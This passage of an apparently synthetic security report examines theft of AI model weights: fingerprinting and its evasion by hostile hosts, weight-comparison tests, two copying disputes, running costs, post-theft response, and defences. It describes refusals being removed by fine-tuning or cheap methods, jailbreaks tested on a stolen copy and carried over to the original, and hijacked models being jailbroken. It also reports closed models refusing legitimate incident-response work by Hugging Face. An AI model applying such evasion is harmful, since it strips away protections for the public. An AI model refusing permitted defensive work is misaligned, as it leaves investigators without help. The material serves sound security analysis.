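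| FPEdit | Almost all left after rounding | 99–100% left if the marked model is at least 80% of the mix, 58% at 70% | 100% |
| KinGuard | More left than with its rivals | Close to 100% left | Not among the ten tested |

The scheme in the top row appears to be the one *DNF* calls HashChain. The two papers disagree about Instructional Fingerprint, perhaps because they trained the models differently. *KinGuard* used up to 52,000 examples and went through them twice, while *DNF* used 5,000 from each of two collections. Researchers in this field usually test their own scheme against older ones and find that theirs does better. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), which generates the extra weights for a fingerprint from a text description, similarly reports that most of its models kept the fingerprint through fine-tuning.

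A customer who fine-tunes a model is usually not trying to hide anything. Nasery and colleagues instead assumed a host who has the weights, knows how the scheme works but not the secret questions, and wants to keep giving paying users good answers. For eight of the ten schemes, every secret question failed to identify the model, and for the other two, 94% and 65% failed. The models remained useful, as measured by four public benchmarks.

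Most of the schemes failed because their fingerprints were conspicuous. Some used questions that looked like gibberish, some produced the odd reply with unnaturally high confidence, and some accepted only an exact match. FPEdit, which does well in the other columns, gave no protection here. The scheme with the 65% figure spreads a statistical preference over many replies, so it doesn't depend on any single one. Getting the expected reply to a secret question is therefore strong evidence of copying, but not getting it proves very little if the host had reason to expect the question.

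### Comparing two models that nobody marked

Models also have natural fingerprints. Training from scratch starts with random weights, and traces of them remain through extensive later training.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, use this to calculate how likely a resemblance is to be an accident. They compare the models' embedding tables, which hold a row of *n* numbers for each token. For the tokens that both models know, they find the rotation that best turns one table into the other. Between unrelated models, this rotation is random. If one model derives from the other, the rotation is close to leaving everything in place, or to a plain reordering of the columns. A score *c*, which can be at most *n*, measures how close. The chance that two unrelated models would reach this score is at most about

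*p* = *n*! × e^(−*c*²/2)

The factor *n*! allows for all the possible reorderings.

To test the method, they gave a small Qwen model a new tokenizer and a blank embedding table, then trained it on 12 billion tokens. With *n* = 896, the probability of reaching the final score of 325.9 by chance is about 1 in 10²⁰⁸⁰⁶. At 1.64 billion tokens, the score was 94.5, which was not yet significant. They also added random noise to the embedding table of a Llama model. When the noise was as large as the weights, the model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, about the level of guessing, but the match was still above 99% of its maximum. They concede that some combinations of changes might escape the method.

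Zhang and Goldstein also tested whether similar training data makes weights similar, which someone accused of copying might claim in defence. They trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets, and only models with the same starting point matched. This supports the method, but two honest teams who happened to use the same design and starting point would also look related.

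Methods that use only a model's files do well on LeaFBench, a public benchmark with 149 model instances. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), Zhang and Goldstein compared five methods at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs. The two that need to run the models caught 37% and 63% of related pairs. The three that look only at the weights caught 94%, 99% and 100%, with the highest score going to Zhang and Goldstein's own method. *SELF* (2025), also weight-based, reports an attempt to disguise a Llama model as an unrelated Qwen model by fine-tuning. This made the model much less useful but changed its fingerprint only slightly.

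*Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts large collections of models by reducing each table of weights to a single number, which describes the mix of directions in which the table stretches its inputs strongly or weakly. Llama 3.1 and its descendant Tulu 3 both came out at about 2.85, while Llama 2 was clearly different. One number per table is weaker evidence than a match between whole tables, but an owner could give these numbers to a public library of models, which could check new uploads against them without holding the secret weights.

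Comparing answers is harder. *SetPrint* (2026) sends both models the beginnings of four programming problems, then versions with a few letters swapped, and looks at how the answers change, using only 200 answers from each model. But similar answers don't prove that two models share weights. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open questions. Imitation models are even harder to distinguish from copies, because their developers trained them to answer like the original. A test based on answers may correctly link two models without being able to distinguish theft of the weights from distillation.

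### Why a good test still accuses the innocent

If an investigator runs a test with a 1% false positive rate on 10,000 hosted models, one of which is stolen, it will flag about 100 legitimate models and, at best, the stolen one. A flagged model therefore has about a 1% chance of being the stolen one. Zhang and colleagues put the number of models on public platforms in the hundreds of thousands. Testing 300,000 models would produce about 3,000 false alarms.

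A second test with the same error rate would leave only one innocent model flagged alongside the stolen one, if the two tests' errors are unrelated. They may be related, because a good imitation of the original could falsely match on both. Starting with fewer suspects helps more. If a tip has reduced the list to ten models, one of them stolen, the test will produce 0.09 false alarms on average, and a flagged model is about 92% likely to be the stolen one.

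An investigator who has both models' files can almost eliminate false alarms by comparing their weights. The investigator can call two models related only if the chance of unrelated models matching so closely is at most 1 in 10¹⁰. If the theory behind that figure is right, the chance of any false alarm in 10,000 comparisons is about one in a million.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is hard to establish for tests based on answers. *CertClaim* (2026) tried five methods on coding services that really did run the model they advertised, GPT-6.1 Sol. The methods wrongly flagged between 0% and 66.7% of them. The tests were meant to catch providers who secretly substitute another model, not thieves, but false alarms are the same problem in both cases. Two methods raised no false alarms in 36 honest cases, but their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9.7%. To be reasonably sure that the rate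 is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 honest cases with no false alarms.

### What convinced people in two public disputes

In June 2024, someone posting on the GitHub page of MiniCPM, a family of models from the Chinese group OpenBMB, accused a Stanford project called Llama3-V of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Both models were built on Meta's Llama 3, so a general resemblance between them did not prove copying. Zhang and Goldstein describe a much more specific test, which used rare ancient Chinese inscriptions as questions and the corresponding modern characters as answers. An independent team was very unlikely to have produced a model with this skill by chance, so the skill worked as a fingerprint even though nobody had planted it as one. Nasery and colleagues call Llama3-V a derivative published without proper attribution, and report that public scrutiny of this kind led to its withdrawal.

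The other dispute is unresolved. On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by enlarging it into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention tables, which control how a model relates the words of a text to one another. It then compared how this spread changes from layer to layer in different models. The average correlation between the two models was 0.927, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most pairs. The method also found strong similarities between models publicly known to be related, including one that had been enlarged into a mixture-of-experts model in the same way.

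Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. It said it had developed and trained the model independently and had not based it on "incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Pangu's code. Huawei answered that it followed open-source licences and marked such code as they require (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's*, 2025). This is a reasonable reply, since a developer can lawfully reuse published code without using anyone's weights. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July.

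Some commenters objected that the spread of the weights was too crude a measure to show descent. The paper's own results partly support them. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so models that a single team trained in similar ways can come close to 0.927 without one being a copy of the other. Each correlation also rests on only one number per layer. The accusers hurt their credibility by speculating about Huawei's motives and accusing its staff of misconduct. Somebody removed their analysis from GitHub, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that it was still available in a web archive.

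Later evidence is more favourable to the method, which caught 99% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. But HonestAGI had compared 66 pairs drawn from twelve models. If all the pairs were unrelated and independent, a 1% error rate would still give almost an even chance that at least one was wrongly flagged. LeaFBench also has no enlarged models of the kind Pangu is supposed to be. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among models of "unclear origin". Saved checkpoints from the start of Pangu's training would be better evidence than either side produced, because a model trained from scratch starts with random weights, while an enlarged one starts with its parent's.

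The inscription test was easy to understand, and anyone with the model could repeat it. Nobody had yet measured the correlation's error rate, so people had to accept the statistic on trust.

### Why a private copy offers nothing to test

The accused developers in both disputes had published their models. But if an intelligence service or a competitor runs a stolen model on its own machines and lets only its own staff use it, the owner can't get the model's files, probabilities or answers. The watermark is still in the weights, and the model would still give its odd reply to the secret question, but the owner can't check for either. If the thief puts the copy behind a public product, the owner can see its answers, but hostile hosts and false alarms are again a problem.

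Marks in the text that a model writes don't help much either. In the common method, which Yoon and colleagues summarise, the serving program slightly favours a secret set of tokens, and the owner later checks whether a suspicious text contains unusually many of them. Because the serving program adds the mark, a thief who runs the weights with different software produces text without it. Some developers train a similar preference into the weights, but the owner still has to find enough of the thief's text to detect the preference, and can't do so if the text appears only in reports that stay inside an intelligence service.

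### Traces outside the model

If there is no model to examine, the owner has to look for evidence of the theft or of the people involved. The owner's access logs and traffic records may show the copying, though earlier cases revealed gaps in such records. Brown and colleagues point out that an inference server does one predictable job, so odd traffic should be easy to recognise. But the server's use of computing power varies so much with demand that an intruder's work could go unnoticed.

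A thief's computing use is a poor clue that they are running a stolen copy. At 4 bits, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, or about 560 with the scaling factors that most formats add. A single server with eight 80-gigabyte accelerators has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run the model for a small group of users, and it looks like any other server running a large model. Serving millions of customers would take far more hardware, but a thief who did that would already be exposing the model's answers to those customers.

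A cloud company can check who its customers are before it rents them accelerators. This could stop someone who uses a false name or a stolen credit card, and it helps police who already have a suspect. The check does not reveal which model the customer runs. The provider could compare stored files with a list of hashes from the owner, but changing a single weight completely changes the hash, so a copy that has been rounded or fine-tuned would not match. Confidential computing hides customers' workloads from the provider, and would hide a thief's too. States and large companies can avoid these checks by using their own hardware.

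Reselling a stolen copy exposes the thief much more than using it privately. A buyer will want proof that the weights are genuine, and the seller can provide it only by handing over part of the file or letting the buyer query the model. If the buyer is an undercover investigator or decides to inform the owner, the owner can test those weights or the model's answers. Each sale also adds people who know about the copy and have less reason to protect the thief.

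Informants may be the owner's best chance of discovering a theft if the thief never sells or publishes anything. The calculation for leaks by a company's own staff also applies to the thief's organisation. If 200 people know that their model is stolen, and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it each year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true chance per person is unknown and is probably much lower in an intelligence service, which can also keep most users from knowing where the model came from.

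An informant would need to smuggle out only part of the model. A single table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights takes up about 134 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. If the owner has marked every layer, that one table could be enough to show which server the copy came from, and when.

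## What a copy can be used for and what limits the damage

An owner who proves that someone stole its model doesn't get the copy back. The damage depends on what the holder can do with the weights and for how long.

### What it takes to run a copy

A model of 1.05 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1.05 terabytes. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total, according to *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from Discoverer, a Bulgarian supercomputing centre. The weights fit with 78 gigabytes to spare, but the server also needs room for cached computations, which grow with the length and number of conversations. By default, the serving software vLLM uses only 90% of each accelerator's memory, or 1,015 gigabytes across the server, which is too little to load this model. Raising the limit to 95%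 would leave about 22 gigabytes for everything except the weights.

In practice, operators use two such servers. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2 Deployment Guide* both give 16 accelerators as the minimum for running an 8-bit model of about a trillion parameters with long conversations. Eight are enough for a 4-bit model from the same family, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*. The newer Kimi K3 is harder to run. Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators, puts its files at 1,561 gigabytes, which alone would fill at least twelve H200s.

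From October 2026, the cloud company Nebius charges $5.40 an hour for one H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Sixteen cost $86.40 an hour, or about $760,000 a year. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rental prices had risen 160% since January. A year's rent is still far less than the cost of developing a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, puts at hundreds of millions of dollars.

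Serving the public takes more hardware. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test on 128 H200s, in which four servers processed the prompts and twelve generated the answers. The four could process 224,000 tokens a second, or 112 prompts of 2,000 tokens each, which is nearly 10 million prompts a day. At Nebius's price, the whole system costs $691 an hour, or less than a fifth of a cent per prompt. LMSYS's figure of $0.21 per million output tokens is lower than the full cost because it assumes a price of $2.30 per GPU per hour and seems to count only the twelve servers that generate answers. Agents also cost more to serve, because their inputs are typically 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, according to LMSYS.

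RAND's budgets for its classes of attacker cover the theft rather than the use of the copy, but they give a rough idea of who could afford to run one:

| Attackers and budget | Time on 16 accelerators | Time on 128 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs, $1,000 | 12 hours | 1.4 hours |
| OC2: professional opportunists, $10,000 | 5 days | 14 hours |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, $1 million | 16 months | 2 months |
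| OC4: standard state operations, $10 million | 13 years | 20 months |

An amateur could try the model out, or run it extremely slowly on cheaper machines. A criminal gang could use it privately for a year but would struggle to fund a large public service unless customers paid for it. States and large companies could do either. Many already own the hardware, and others can buy it openly. Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* lists a server in China with eight of NVIDIA's slower H20 cards, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, for 3.25 million yuan, a little under half a million dollars.

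### What the holder gains

Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. It could do this partly because it oversaw the system the model ran on. Someone with a private copy has no account for the operator to ban, and the operator's monitoring and filters do not come with the weights.

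Some criminals already hijack other people's AI models to avoid bans. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes an attack program that the security firm Symantec caught with a fake unprotected AI service. The program looks for exposed models and uses them to plan break-ins, so its operators stay anonymous and the victims pay. But the operators lose a hijacked model as soon as its owner secures it, and they had to include a jailbreak to overcome commercial models' refusals. A stolen copy would remain available permanently, and its holder could work on overcoming its refusals in private.

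The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so the evidence on what a thief could do comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to the report, a stolen closed model would probably pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations.

Models refuse harmful requests because their developers trained them to, and further training can weaken these refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and scored the harmfulness of their answers from 0 to 1. It counted only altered models that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general exam, because some altered models score high for harmfulness but may be too damaged to help anyone. Every model reached at least 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. Most of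 the tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Altering a frontier model takes more hardware, but a thief who trains only an adapter needs much less than the original developer did.

Few developers have published tests of their own models under hostile fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported running such tests before release.

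The thief can also use the copy to prepare attacks on the original, which is usually still serving customers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a review of research on open models, reports that people who can see the weights find stronger jailbreaks than people who can only send requests, and that some of these jailbreaks also work on other models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) found that jailbreaks transfer better between models that represent text similarly. An exact copy represents text the same way as the original, so a jailbreak that defeats the copy's refusals should normally defeat the original's too. The thief can try thousands of versions on the copy without anyone noticing. The attack still has to get past the operator's filters, which the thief can't study in the weights.

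*One Leak Away* (2025) warns that the danger extends to models that the developer or its customers fine-tuned from the stolen one. Evasion may be the main reason to steal a model that detects fraud or spam. SecurityWeek points out that a criminal could learn from the weights how the system recognises fraud and how to get round it. Theft of the weights does less harm to the privacy of the training data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* reports that access to the weights makes it only slightly easier to tell whether a particular text was in that data.

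### What the holder lacks

The owner's later improvements don't reach a stolen copy. The thief also lacks the search systems, software tools and other services that the owner connects to the model, although open-source substitutes exist for many of them. If the thief took agents' notes about a company's software, those notes go out of date as the company changes the software.

Serving a model efficiently takes engineering work beyond having the weights. The team that ran Kimi K2 on 128 accelerators had a published design, open-source software and computing time from NVIDIA. It still had to spread the model's 384 experts over the machines and add 96 duplicate experts to balance the load. Someone who stole a model with an unpublished design would have to do comparable work alone, although a slow, improvised setup is enough to serve a few users.

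For a competitor, the more important gap is training know-how. RAND's 2026 study reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who has only the weights gets the result of that progress but not the know-how to continue it. But an insider may also take code and documents, and an established AI developer has engineers who can train the copy further or use its answers to improve the company's own models. The organisations best able to steal a frontier model therefore need the missing know-how least.

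### How quickly a copy ages

Someone who steals the world's best AI model will probably not have the best model for long. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's combined score of AI ability for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

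A stolen frontier model loses its advantage over free ones once anyone can download something equally good. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's score. These two figures are hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's trend for the leading models of 14 points a year, since 8 points would take about seven months at that rate. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The advantage might therefore last between four months and about a year.

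Egress limits can reduce the commercial value of a theft even when they fail to stop it, because the stolen model ages while it is being copied. If a thief spent 187.5 days extracting a compressed copy through the answers of a text-only service, the leading models would gain about 7 points in that time. The copy would then be only slightly better than models anyone can download, and compression may have damaged it. A thief who finished in half an hour would keep the whole advantage.

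For a rival country, a stolen model would mainly save time. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A Chinese developer that copied the leading American model on its release day would gain roughly that much time, but would fall behind again unless it learned from the copy or stole the next model.

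A copy keeps its abilities as it ages, so a model that can help someone design a pathogen in 2026 can still do so in 2030. Better defences may make those abilities less dangerous, which seems likely to happen faster in computer security than in biology. Epoch AI reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic released Mythos. Once users install the fixes, a stolen model has fewer of those flaws to exploit. Vaccines and better detection of outbreaks usually take much longer to develop and distribute.

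As free models spread, a stolen copy may add little danger, but only because the same ability is available to everyone. An old stolen model could still be more dangerous than newer free ones in a particular field if the developers of the free models left the relevant material out of their training data.

### What the operator can do after a theft

The operator should first cut off the intruder's access, starting with outgoing connections. If the transfer is still running, this leaves the intruder with only a partial copy, which is usually of little use.

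Investigators should isolate the affected servers but leave them switched on, because cutting the power erases memory that may hold the intruder's programs and keys. They should then save the contents of memory and disks, and copy the logs to a system the intruder can't reach before any are automatically deleted. A memory image of an inference server contains the model weights the server was using, so the operator has to protect the image as carefully as the model.

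Once the evidence is safe, the operator replaces every password and key that the intruder could have read. Changing them all at once is best, because an intruder who notices one key failing may use another to create a new account. This step guards only against another theft.

Investigators also have to establish what was copied. They can compare the files that the compromised accounts could read with the access logs and the amount of outgoing traffic. This determines who is at risk, because the theft of a base model mainly affects the developer, while stolen adapters or agents' notes may expose customers' secrets. Safety measures in AI models can hinder this work. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, advanced closed models refused to help reverse-engineer the attack because they misclassified the work as an attempted attack, according to CBS News. Hugging Face used open-weight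 models instead. An operator that expects to use AI in an investigation should check beforehand which models will assist with such work.

The operator can warn people before it finishes investigating. Customers need time to change any passwords that the thief may hold, and signatories to the EU's code of practice have only five days to report a serious breach. The operator can also contact the police, who can search buildings and seize machines when a company cannot. Customers should also know where to get genuine versions of any files the company distributes, because a thief could alter the stolen model and publish it under the original name. *Can Open Be Too Open?* describes this trick for open-weight models.

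Meanwhile, the operator should assume that the thief is using the copy to look for weaknesses in the original. The operator can tighten its filters, watch for jailbreaks that succeed on the first attempt, and retrain the deployed model to refuse more reliably. The findings of Angell and colleagues suggest that attacks prepared on the copy will work less well as the deployed model becomes less like the copy. Light retraining may change the model too little to help, so moving customers to the next model as soon as it is ready is probably better. These changes protect the service but do not make the copy itself any less dangerous.

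Takedown requests and lawsuits are the main steps that can still affect a completed copy. American law shields a hosting site from copyright claims over its users' files if the site removes them promptly after a valid notice, so most sites comply. Removal doesn't delete the copies people already have, as Meta found with LLaMA. Whether copyright covers weights is also unsettled, because a training program, not a person, produces them.

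Trade-secret law fits stolen weights better. It protects valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so a company that gave hundreds of people unnecessary access may have a weaker claim. If the owner can prove its case, perhaps with a watermark, a court can award damages and order the holder to stop using the weights and delete them. In exceptional cases, an American court can have the files seized before the holder knows about the lawsuit. The owner must act before the weights become widely known, because they then lose their protection as a secret, though the original thief remains liable.

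A court order can seriously harm a company with offices, customers or bank accounts in the model owner's country, because the court can block products the company built on the stolen weights. An order has little effect on an anonymous uploader and practically none on a foreign intelligence service.

### Protection built in before a theft

If an operator releases the key for its encrypted weights only to hardware that passes attestation, a stolen disk, backup or container image is useless to the thief. The measure does not help against someone who forges an attestation report or copies the decrypted weights from memory.

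A stricter design would keep the weights scrambled even in the accelerator's memory and have the chip unscramble them as it calculates. A thief who copied the memory would then need the same chip, or its key, to use the weights. Researchers have proposed such schemes, mostly for small image-recognition models. To protect a frontier model, a scheme would have to keep up with the model's speed and resist a thief who retrains the scrambled weights until they become useful again.

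Other measures accept that someone may run the model and try to preserve its refusals. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates hostile fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM tries to make such fine-tuning backfire, so that a model trained on harmful examples also loses its general ability. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both against cheap methods that involve no fine-tuning. The table shows the share of harmful requests that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered before and after the most effective single method, on three standard sets of requests:

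| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM hardly helped. TAR did better, but its protection on HarmBench is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives different figures, 68% and 77%, for TAR's last two results. The researchers also counted a request as answered if any of 96 variations of the method worked, though ten well-chosen variations achieved most of the effect. They conclude that both defences suppress harmful knowledge without removing it from the weights. Their own additional defence reduced the success rates by 10–20%.

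Defences against fine-tuning have also done poorly in tests. Hossain and colleagues tested five versions of a Llama model with added defences, including TAR, and tampering defeated them all. They also cite a review which found that inventors often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, whereas the best result in other researchers' tests was several hundred. These defences would at most make extra work for a capable thief, and a competitor who wants the model for ordinary business has no need to remove its refusals.

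Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Hossain and colleagues mention this alternative but concentrate on refusals. A thief who copied such a model would have to find the missing knowledge and teach it to the model, which should be harder than weakening a refusal. However, the model is also less useful to legitimate biologists and chemists. This approach is much harder to apply to cyber attacks, because finding flaws in software takes the same skills as writing and repairing it.
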